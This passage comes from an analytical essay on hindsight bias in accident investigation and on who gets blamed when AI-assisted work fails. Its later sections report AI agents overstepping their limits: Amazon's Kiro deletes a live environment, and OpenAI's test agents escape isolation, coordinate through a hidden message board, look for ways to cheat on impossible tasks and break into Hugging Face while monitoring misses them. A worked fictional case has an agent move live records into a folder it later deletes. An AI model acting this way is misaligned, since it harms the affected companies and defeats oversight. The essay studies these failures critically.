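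More seriously, the accounts also differed in their facts. The lead author wrote the two alternatives and included true information that the original left out. One reader of the personal stories, for instance, mentioned that both fitters feared their risk assessment form would be used against them. A reader who learns this has a good reason to propose changing the form, whatever the style of the report. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an investigator's choice of what to include changes the remedies readers propose, but it doesn't show how much the wording matters by itself. Even among readers of the original report, 72% of the proposals were about equipment, procedures or management. The experiment also can't show which proposals would have prevented more accidents.

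### How far investigators use these methods

Goode, Salmon and colleagues write in *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* that systems thinking is now the dominant approach in the safety science literature. The evidence on practice is older and less encouraging. Dien and colleagues report a 2001 survey of 49 organisations in 15 European countries, in which 69% had an internal procedure for investigating accidents, but most had no particular method and only 20% recommended one. The methods named most often included fault trees and human error analysis, and nobody named a method for analysing organisations. The survey predates Leveson's publication of STAMP, so it can't show how widely investigators use CAST.

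In 2012 Dien and colleagues judged, from published reports but without giving a count, that transport investigators such as the NTSB still concentrated on technical failures and front-line staff. The NTSB's probable causes for San Antonio, San Francisco and Tempe name only what the driver or crew did, which fits that judgment to some extent, but its probable cause for the Royal Majesty does not fit. The NTSB's recommendations are also mostly systemic, so counting only the causes understates how far its investigators looked.

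Britain had no national body for investigating road crashes in 2019. In the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Stanton recommended AcciMap to a project that was planning one. Stanton and colleagues accepted that such a body could not examine all of the roughly 1,700 deaths a year, and suggested starting with crashes that kill several people and recurring types of crash.

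### Weak evidence for remote causes

Each arrow on an AcciMap represents a causal claim, and these claims become harder to support the further they are from the crash. Stanton and Salmon described the wider influences at Tempe as "necessary for the collision to occur". This is a strong counterfactual claim, because it implies that Herzberg would have lived if any one of them had been absent.

The support can weaken quickly, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose that an attentive operator would have had an 85% chance of preventing the crash, and that a second person in the car would have had a 90% chance of keeping the driver attentive. A second operator would then have had about a 77% chance of preventing the crash. If stricter state oversight had a 70% chance of making Uber keep two operators, it would have had about a 54% chance of preventing the crash. If international standards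 had a 30% chance of leading Arizona to that stricter oversight, their chance of preventing the crash would have been about 16%. Standards might also have helped in other ways, for example by requiring software that expects jaywalkers, so the last figure is probably too low, but it would have to be much higher before anyone could call the absence of standards necessary for the crash.

The fault tree shows this problem more clearly. A fault tree joins causes with OR gates, where one cause is enough, or AND gates, where all are needed. Stanton and colleagues used only AND gates because they were representing a real event. Their tree therefore implies that Herzberg would have crossed there only if the drugs, the misleading pavement, the poor signs and the route to the shelter were all present. But Uber's operators often met people crossing outside crosswalks, and those conditions probably did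 not all apply to each of them. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor as something that made the accident more likely is much easier to defend.

A standard that had only a 16% chance of preventing this crash may still be worth adopting, because it would apply to every company that tests cars, whereas a lesson for Vasquez would apply to one driver. Analysts can reasonably recommend it without claiming that its absence explains Herzberg's death.

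### Shared responsibility

Critics also worry that if 19 actors contributed to a death, nobody has to answer for it. The boxes on an AcciMap are not weighted, so the missing international standards look as important as the operator's phone use, which can be convenient for a company involved in the accident. A recommendation addressed to "international influences" obliges nobody in particular to reply, whereas the NTSB sends each of its recommendations to a named body.

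CAST is less open to this objection because the analyst has to write down who was responsible for what. But Leveson teaches that operator error "is a product of the environment in which it occurs". I think this is a good assumption to start from but a poor conclusion. If the environment alone explained Vasquez's conduct, most of Uber's lone operators should have been streaming television too. Uber found 18 phone violations, but we can't tell from them whether she was typical without knowing how many operators it employed and checked.

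Reiman and Rollenhagen acknowledge that a no-blame approach conflicts with the belief that people should be accountable for their actions. They point to Reason's "just culture", where an organisation distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable blame. Systemic analysis alone isn't enough to draw that distinction, because listing the conditions that made an act likely doesn't show whether the person could fairly have been expected to resist them. Vasquez broke a clear rule that she knew, and would have broken it whether or not Arizona had good laws.

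### Hindsight about managers

Moving attention from the operator to the organisation does not remove hindsight bias. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, most participants found a city negligent after a flood.

In their HFACS version of Tempe, Stanton and colleagues listed Uber's "failure to identify risky behaviours" when it planned its testing, and wrote that a proper analysis "could have alerted Uber" to the danger of operators not watching the road. The New Zealand authority warns investigators about this kind of phrase, here applied to a company. Stanton and colleagues may well have been right, since decades-old research had shown that people monitor automation poorly. But they did not show what Uber's planners knew or which other risks the planners were weighing. In their CAST version, they likewise fault Volvo for letting Uber's engineers switch off Volvo's braking system, although there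 was a technical reason to do so.

Reiman and Rollenhagen make a similar point about organisations to the one Dekker made about the Cali pilots. Investigators who search an organisation after an accident usually find departures from its rules, and some treat every departure as a cause. A manager also sees far more reports than an operator sees warning lights, so the report that mattered is at least as easy to pick out afterwards as the warning light that mattered.

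To fault an organisation, investigators need evidence from before the accident and a comparison with others in the same position. For Uber, the earlier phone violations provide some of that evidence, and Cruise's two-person crews provide some basis for comparison. The case against Arizona is weaker because it rests largely on what the state had not required, and in 2018 there were no national testing standards to compare it with.

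## Ways to keep the outcome out of a review

Even when investigators base their criticism on evidence from before an accident, knowing the outcome can affect how they interpret that evidence. Reviewers can try to correct for what they know, or someone can withhold the outcome from them. Withholding it works better but is hard to do after a fatal crash.

### Warnings and instructions

The easiest technique is to tell reviewers about hindsight bias and ask them to disregard the outcome. Fischhoff asked students to do this, and they mostly failed. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) list other failed attempts, such as urging people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers and alerting people to the bias.

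Their flood experiment also tested an instruction to participants. The city could prevent a $1 million flood by paying a drawbridge operator $100,000 a year, so hiring him made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. At a hearing before the flood, 24% of participants wanted to hire him, and at a trial after it, 57.7% held the city liable. In a second version of the trial, the judge told participants that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways the event might have gone differently, but 56.0% still held the city liable. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of the instruction.

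Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, argues that such instructions come too late. He gave 132 people a short legal case about a prank or a political rally that had ended in harm, and warned half of them about the bias before they read it. Those who were warned put the likelihood of harm at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for those who were not.

That is a large drop, but Conklin had no group that did not know the ending, so he could not tell whether the warning made people more accurate or just made them give lower numbers. The warning told people that they tend to overestimate, which invited lower numbers. Judging from the reported significance level, the drop was nearly half a standard deviation. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average bias of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The warning may therefore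 have pushed some people below the estimate they would have given without knowing the ending. Timing may not explain the result either, since Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave a first instruction before the testimony, although after describing the flood.

Conklin also describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged auditors. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one, which called the use of outcome information "inappropriate and unfair", reduced the bias. An investigator who followed the stronger warning might also excuse real negligence.

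In one of its tools, CSA Group, a Canadian standards body, directs investigation programmes to establish how investigators will identify bias in their own thinking. This seems optimistic, because the students Baron and Hershey studied were sure they had ignored the outcome when they had not.

### Listing other ways it could have gone

Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and asked how likely each of three diagnoses was. Some learned that one diagnosis was correct and had to give the estimates they would have made without knowing this. Hindsight bias was less frequent, but not eliminated, among those who first wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

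Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their instruction failed because participants only had to imagine alternatives, not write them down. Conklin reports mixed results in legal settings. Mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of other outcomes showed less bias, but a similar exercise made no difference to practising state judges. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in their review that considering alternative causal explanations can reduce the bias.

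Asking people to list more alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students Fischhoff's story of the war in Nepal. Students who did not know who had won gave either side a 48% chance on average. Those who knew the winner and wrote nothing gave that side 58%. Those who knew the winner and had to list two ways the other side could have won gave the winner 54%, but those who had to list ten gave it 68%, roughly doubling the bias compared with writing nothing. The students asked for ten listed fewer than nine on average and found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways the war could have ended.

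The groups had only about 20 people each, and the 54% did not differ significantly from either the 48% or the 58%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ten is too many than that two is enough. In a later pair of studies, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. The long list again increased the bias, except among people who blamed their difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives also increased the bias, probably because frowning feels like effort.

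An investigator could use this technique by writing down two reasons why an attentive person might have missed the cue. For the San Antonio crash, he might write that drivers do not expect a stopped car in sparse traffic, and that at night the lights of a stopped car can look like those of a moving one. If he struggles to think of a third reason, he should consider that he may know too little about night driving before concluding that none exists.

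### Blinding, with radiology as an example

In an outcome-blind review, the judges do not know how the case ended. Every experiment that includes a group not told the ending in effect tests blinding, because blinding would remove the gap between that group and the others. In Plaum and colleagues' abdominal pain case, the gap was 40 percentage points.

A hospital committee usually reviews a doctor's work because a patient came to harm, and the file describes the harm. To hide the outcome from the committee, someone outside it can remove everything recorded after the disputed decision. This is easier in radiology than in most jobs, because a colleague can look at the same X-ray and do the same task.

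In 1993 the radiologist Jennifer Harvey and two colleagues reviewed the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Readers who did not know where the cancer had appeared found signs of it in about 41% of the women. Reviewers who started from the known cancer found signs in about 75%. In Dekker's terms, the signs were available in three-quarters of the cases but observable in far fewer. If the informed reviewers also saw everything that the blinded readers found, the blinded readers missed about 45% of the cancers that looked visible afterwards. Conklin notes the same problem with medical expert witnesses, who are more likely to say that a radiologist should have identified a shadow as a tumour when they already know that it is one.

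Blinding often fails because reviewers can guess the outcome. Radiologists who receive a single X-ray from a hospital's lawyers will assume that somebody missed something and search until they find it. The remedy is to mix the disputed image with images from uneventful cases and not say which is which.

Suppose a hospital shows the scan to 20 radiologists who don't know the outcome, and 12 of them report the shadow that their colleague overlooked. About 40% of competent readers would then miss it, so the original miss is weak evidence that the colleague was careless. A small panel gives only a rough estimate. If all of five readers find the shadow, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. If all of 20 find it, the rate could still be as low as about 86%.

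The mixture of cases shown to a panel has to resemble ordinary work, because people miss more when there is little to find, as in the laboratory study of road hazards that the NTSB cited after the San Antonio crash. If half of the panel's X-rays show tumours, the radiologists will learn to expect them and find more than they normally would. But if only one in a hundred does, each radiologist must read a hundred images to be tested on one tumour.

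The readers on a blinded panel also know that they are taking part in a test, which probably makes them more careful. If they miss a cue, a tired officer at the end of a watch could easily have missed it too. A panel that notices the cue is less persuasive, because the officer might still have missed it for ordinary reasons.

### Revealing the evidence in stages

Reviewers who must eventually learn the outcome can write down their judgment first. Forensic scientists call a version of this sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile, so the profile cannot influence which faint marks she counts. Later versions let her revise the interpretation afterwards if she documents the change.

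The best-known evidence shows how background information might bias analysts more than how to prevent it. In 2011 Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a real rape case without telling them the background. The original analysts knew that another suspect had implicated the man being tested, and they had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed. The background may have influenced the original analysts, but laboratories also differ in their methods. The study also did not test whether revealing the evidence in a set order would have helped.

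Medicine has an older version, the clinicopathological conference, in which a doctor reasons through a real case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Collins, in *Hindsight*, describes a 1988 study by Dawson and colleagues, who interrupted eight of these conferences. Half the audience estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis before the pathologist spoke, and the other half did so afterwards, trying to answer as if they did not know the diagnosis. The second group rated the correct diagnosis about 12 points higher on average. Only the most senior doctors judging the hardest cases did not show the bias. Writing down an estimate beforehand preserves what people thought, but Dawson's study does not show that it makes their later opinions fairer.

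*Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* (Waliany, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a Stanford medical school course based on the same principle. A facilitator revealed real cases visit by visit to a doctor who had not seen them. Students reported that they understood better how clinicians reason, but nobody measured hindsight bias. One of the 15 doctors the school invited declined because they were reluctant to take part without seeing the case first. Accident reviewers may feel the same, since a blinded expert can miss the answer in front of colleagues.

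Accident records would suit review in stages quite well. A reviewer who does not know the outcome could follow events on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit minute by minute, saying at each pause what she expects next and what she would check. But someone who knows the outcome has to prepare the record and choose which readings to include. The pauses can also give the outcome away if they fall just before each missed cue. Pausing at fixed intervals and including several uneventful hours would reduce both problems.

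### Reviewing routine work

Blinding cannot correct for how a case was chosen for review. Suppose three in ten night shifts at a plant include a 20-minute gap in monitoring, and one of those shifts ends in an explosion. Blinded judges may rightly call the monitoring on that shift poor. They would say the same of the other shifts with such a gap, but nobody asks them to review those. If the plant disciplines only that one operator, the outcome has still decided who gets punished, even though it did not influence the judges.

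Reviewers can instead sample ordinary work, whatever its result. Many American radiologists do something like this through the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme. A radiologist who compares a new scan with an old one also scores a colleague's report on the old one. The score reflects how detectable a missed finding was, separating an understandable miss from one that a radiologist should catch most of the time. The scoring is not fully blind, because the new scan may show what the old abnormality became. A reviewer who saw only the old scan would give a fairer score.

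In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. Observers on American Airlines' flights could have reported how often crews skipped verifying a computer entry, which was the missing fact in the Cali case. Crews probably behave better than usual when they know someone is watching, so these audits are likely to underestimate lapses.

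Reviewers of routine work can also be too lenient, as the Dutch doctors were about poor chest pain care when the patient did well. Mixing in a few records from shifts that ended badly, with each record cut off before the event, would give reviewers a reason to take every record seriously.

### After a fatal accident

Lawyers have tried to avoid the same problem by splitting trials, so that jurors first decide whether the defendant was negligent and hear about the injury only if they find that he was. Kamin and Rachlinski note that this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they doubt that a court could keep jurors from knowing that an accident had occurred. Conklin adds that the injured person may have to testify in the first part, perhaps in a neck brace. Defendants win more often in split trials, but experiments on whether splitting reduces the bias have given mixed results.

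Accident investigators are harder to shield from the outcome than jurors, because their job is to explain a crash they already know about. But they can test whether a competent person would have noticed the cue by using people who do not know which accident is under review. These people could watch an hour of road footage or a simulated bridge display that includes the failure, and the investigators would count how many responded in time. This is harder for famous crashes, because experts may recognise the place or the aircraft. The investigators still have to decide for themselves what the operator was doing, who designed the equipment and what the company knew.

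Investigators can also try to see the scene as the operator did. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked people who had seen a clear photograph to estimate how many others would spot a person in a blurred version. They overestimated, but by less when the researchers showed them where the others had looked. Eye-tracking data could therefore help an investigator judge how noticeable a hazard was, in addition to showing where the operator looked.

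Withholding the outcome can also remove real evidence, a problem judges often face, according to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review. A sensible order is for reviewers to judge the conduct before learning the outcome, then change their judgment only if they can explain in writing what the outcome showed about the facts before the accident.

### How strong the evidence is

The techniques below are ranked by the strength of evidence that they reduce the outcome's influence. The ranking omits routine review, which changes what cases get reviewed more than how each one is judged.

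| Rank | Technique | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding the outcome | Randomised comparisons with practising doctors, and blinded rereading of mammograms |
| 2 | Listing one or two reasons for other outcomes | A trial with neuropsychologists in its favour, mixed results in legal settings, and harm from long lists |
| 3 | Mixing in uneventful cases | Little direct testing, but it stops reviewers from guessing why they have the case |
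| 4 | Revealing evidence in stages | Evidence that background information sways experts, but little on whether staging prevents hindsight bias |
| 5 | Warnings and instructions | Repeated failures, and a success that could be overcorrection |

Most of the evidence on professional investigators comes from workplace safety. Carla MacLean found in her dissertation, *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, that investigators usually know the people and equipment involved in an event and think this knowledge helps them. In mock investigations, information about how safe a worker or machine was biased both students and professionals, and teaching them about tunnel vision reduced the bias. This is a more encouraging result than warnings have had in court experiments, but the bias came from the reputation of the worker or machine, not from knowing the outcome.

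*Investigating Workplace Investigators* (MacLean and Schael, 2026) tested a more recent method, which had less effect. Professionals and students received biasing background information and then a witness statement that mixed opinions with possible facts. Some sorted the opinions from the facts before judging the statement, and others sorted them afterwards. Those who sorted first made fewer sorting mistakes, and the professionals among them treated the statement as less informative. Sorting first did not change what the professionals or the students thought had caused the event, so investigators can apparently become more careful about each piece of evidence and still blame the same person.

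The source of information also matters. *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2024) describes an exercise in which 26 of 40 workplace investigators preferred the option from an officer with an industry background over the one from an officer with a public safety background. *Measuring base rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* tested whether professionals blame a worker more than a tyre when a summary implicates both equally. Neither compared investigators who know that somebody died with investigators who don't, and there is even less evidence on ship, aircraft and road investigators.

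Researchers can find enough professionals for that comparison. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Managing psychological blind spots* describes a controlled trial of bias training with 170 inspectors from Britain's nuclear, environmental and rail regulators. With a group that size, researchers would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting an average-sized hindsight bias.

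## Who was blamed when AI-assisted work failed

Even an outcome-blind review begins after somebody has chosen whose conduct to review. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that after an automated system fails, this choice tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, who takes the blame despite having had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the machine and the company behind it. Elish drew on accidents such as Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France 447.

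Elish's thesis makes a claim about where blame goes and a claim that the person blamed did not deserve it. The second claim needs a standard of control, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a human overseer, someone assigned to monitor or correct an AI system, is morally responsible only if she can change what the system does or what follows from it, knows enough about the situation to act, and has control over her own actions, including her attention. If an overseer is blamed when any of these conditions is missing, Elish's description fits.

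The prosecution of the safety driver in Tempe fits it only partly. Vasquez could see the road and brake. But Sterz and colleagues cite overseeing self-driving vehicles as an example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which weakens the case that Vasquez met the third condition.

### The radiologist and the AI's flag

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how an AI's output changes the blame that a radiologist receives. In their study, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable:

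| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that a radiologist could be worse off missing something an AI correctly found than missing it without AI.

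The gaps are closer to hindsight bias, since the AI's finding makes the abnormality look easier to see. Outcome bias can't explain them, because the radiologist missed the same abnormality in both rows. Treating the AI's finding as evidence about the scan is partly sound, because the AI analyzed it without information about how the case would end, a little like a blinded panel with one member. Its flag shows that the signs were in the image, but not that a person could have seen them, because software can detect patterns that people don't see.

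The flag also means the radiologist overruled a warning rather than missing a shadow unaided, and jurors can reasonably expect more of someone who was warned.

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. People learn to discount a signal that is often false, as the Royal Majesty's officers may have done with the letters on their GPS receiver. But if, say, 2% of scans show a bleed, a flag that is right half the time raises the chance of one from 2% to 50%, and a radiologist needs a good reason to dismiss it. Participants may have heard "wrong half the time" and concluded that the AI was no better than a coin toss. AZmed presents the drop as a benefit of disclosing error rates, but the lower figure is not necessarily fairer.

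Bernstein's team published a follow-up in Nature Health in 2026 with nearly 300 mock jurors in two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice. The blame depended on how much he had checked, which is roughly what Moray and Inagaki asked for. AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether a second look would help the radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

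Participants blamed the radiologist most when the AI had worked and he was free to act on its flag, which fits Elish's thesis badly. The thesis fits better where the AI also failed, since at least half of participants still held him liable, though fewer than when it succeeded. The percentages cover only the radiologist, so they do not show how much participants would have blamed the hospital or the AI's maker.

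### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, a system run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. In the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), unnamed employees said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes on its own, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

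Amazon blamed a 13-hour AWS outage, reportedly caused by its own AI tools, on "user error" and misconfigured access controls (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). The company called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected (Hart, 2026, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*).

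The loose permissions and Kiro's choice of fix could both have been causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with the right permissions, and the loose permissions would probably have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller fix. Amazon named only the permissions as the cause.

Amazon defended that choice by arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made this error, but replied that an AI agent actually made it. That reply doesn't settle much, because it doesn't address how likely each was to make the error. Suppose an engineer with the same task and permissions would delete a live customer system once in 10,000 attempts and an agent once in 100. The agent would then be a contributing factor in ICAO's sense, even though the outage also required the permissions error. If the two rates were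 about equal, Amazon would have a good case, but nobody has published such rates.

It is also unclear who the "user" was, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the access. The phrase "more access than expected" suggests that somebody did not know the agent could delete the environment. If that was the engineer, he lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for responsibility, and "user error" is a fairly good example of a moral crumple zone. Amazon, which employed the engineer and wrote the explanation, also built Kiro and sells it to customers, so it had a clear interest in clearing the product.

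Two details fit less well. Amazon did not publicly name the engineer, so no identifiable person took the blame. Misconfigured access controls are also arguably an organisational failing, which a CAST analyst would attribute to whoever managed permissions at AWS.

Some of the evidence about Amazon's own part comes from before the outage. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked this closely, and the two-person rule shows that the company already thought Kiro needed checking. The safeguards it added afterwards, including mandatory peer review and staff training, are weaker evidence. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging such repairs. Peer review would also catch an engineer's mistake with any tool, so the new rule is consistent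 with Amazon's explanation. The employees who spoke to the newspaper may have had an interest too, since some were sceptical of AI tools.

### OpenAI's staff and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, released its own study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR studied only how the agents behaved. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The study's omission of OpenAI's staff therefore does not clear them of blame, and what is known about their role comes mainly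 from OpenAI.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool gave an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found a message board there too | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
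| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool gave an alert about unusual account activity | They stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios was harsher in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), writing that the company "missed and failed to act on" warning signs.

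The June 27 advice is hard to judge without knowing how often such alerts turn out to be harmless. The agents' task was to hack things, so the on-call staff would have expected some suspicious activity, and OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts they had seen. But the staff had found agents exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network, although the agents were supposed to work in isolation. That was outside the test's limits, so even a reviewer who did not know about the break-in could have questioned the advice.

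The restart on July 7 is easier to criticise. By then OpenAI had found that its software service was compromised and had opened a security incident. It closed the routes it had found, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know of the message board or grasp its significance. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so the information seems to have stopped somewhere between the on-call staff and their leaders.

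Nobody could have read everything the agents wrote as they wrote it. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Even though METR's investigators knew what they were looking for, they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing over six days and relied on AI to analyse most of the transcripts. OpenAI had automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, but this monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research tests. OpenAI's staff therefore depended on security alerts, which pick up only some kinds of activity.

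The test setup made trouble more likely. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR thinks the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The paper describing the test had estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be hacked in the intended way. The agents had read that paper, so this warning was available before the break-in, but it did not say that agents would respond by attacking another company.

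OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts probably matters more. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

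OpenAI's account does not name or criticise any employee. The company promises clearer rules about when to escalate a problem and who may stop a test, which suggests that the on-call staff's authority was unclear. Outside critics also blamed the organisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the monitoring systems inadequate, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance.

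Elish's thesis fails here, since the nearest humans were the on-call staff and they were not blamed. This may be because nobody had the specific job of watching these agents, so there was no obvious person to hold responsible. A company can apparently still protect its technology without blaming an employee. OpenAI stressed that an internal model not meant for release had done most of the damage, and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' actions.

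### Naming an overseer under EU law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires providers, who develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

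Neither duty applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Of the three cases, only the radiologist's AI would clearly fall under these articles. Coding agents are not among the listed uses, and the Act's exemption for testing before a system goes on the market probably covers OpenAI's agents.

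There is a good argument that the AI Act makes it less likely that overseers will be blamed by default. Its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the overseer, so a hospital that gives the job to someone without training or authority is in breach. The Act also requires records, which experts could use to reconstruct what information an overseer had. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because psychologists usually need many decisions to show it. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, for example by checking the times of decisions for signs of lapses in attention. A court that accepted this argument could not call an overseer complacent just because she approved one bad output.

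But the same difficulty protects companies, because if nobody can show that automation bias occurred, it is hard to show that a provider or deployer failed to guard against it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the explicit duty about awareness of the bias rests on the provider alone, although the deployer controls workload and much else that causes it. They think deployers should share the duty, and warn that providers may reduce it to giving notice. An overseer who has signed a page about automation bias then looks more at fault when she misses something, even if the page did not help her notice it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the worst result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means.

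Naming an overseer probably makes that person more likely to be blamed by default unless someone also enforces the rest of Article 26. A deployer can name someone quickly, but a regulator needs evidence to check whether that person has enough authority and support. In the cases here, blame fell on individuals when their roles were clear, as with Vasquez and the radiologist, and otherwise on a company or an anonymous "user". These cases are few and differ in many other ways.

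Before anything goes wrong, a regulator could check whether overseers have enough support. An overseer who must approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a competent person needs three minutes, the deployer has arguably already breached Article 26, even if no one has been harmed.

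## A worked review of an AI-assisted failure

A reviewer who makes 400 approvals a day is easy to blame when one of them ends badly. The case below and its figures are fictional, but the case shows how investigators could find out what such a reviewer was able to notice.

A company stores treatment records for veterinary practices. An AI agent maintains the accounts, such as by merging duplicate entries and clearing out temporary folders. A person has to approve each change. Priya, one of 50 reviewers, handles 400 requests a day at an average of 45 seconds each, which takes five hours. One Thursday, her 312th request is to delete a temporary folder, tmp-0417, and she approves it after 41 seconds. That morning, the agent had moved one practice's live records into the folder while repairing a fault, and another reviewer had approved the move. The deletion destroys six years of the practice's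 records, because the company's backups skip temporary folders.

Each approval looked harmless on its own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. A reviewer can recognise the harm only by connecting the request with earlier steps, which the request does not show.

### Reconstructing the request

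The investigators first have someone who will not be judging Priya copy the records of the agent and the approval tool, along with the versions of both and the instructions reviewers had that day. This is urgent because the next software update could change the agent or the tool. Priya also writes down what she remembers, which may be nothing, since she approved hundreds of similar requests that day.

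Next they reconstruct her screen, queue and alerts. At 15:10 she had 88 requests left, or about 66 minutes of work. The screen showed a one-line description of the action, the folder's size, the agent's own risk label and an amber tag that appears on large deletions. A link led to the folder's history. Screens like this are a known problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

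The investigators then set the request beside ordinary ones.

| | The request at 15:10 | Her other folder deletions that month |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Delete temporary folder tmp-0417 | The same, with a different number |
| Agent's risk label | Low | Nearly always low |
| Size | 38 GB | Usually under 2 GB, but over 30 GB about once a day |
| Amber tag | Yes | On about 23 other requests a day, with no known harm |
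| Folder history | One click away, and showed the live records | One click away, and almost always uninteresting |

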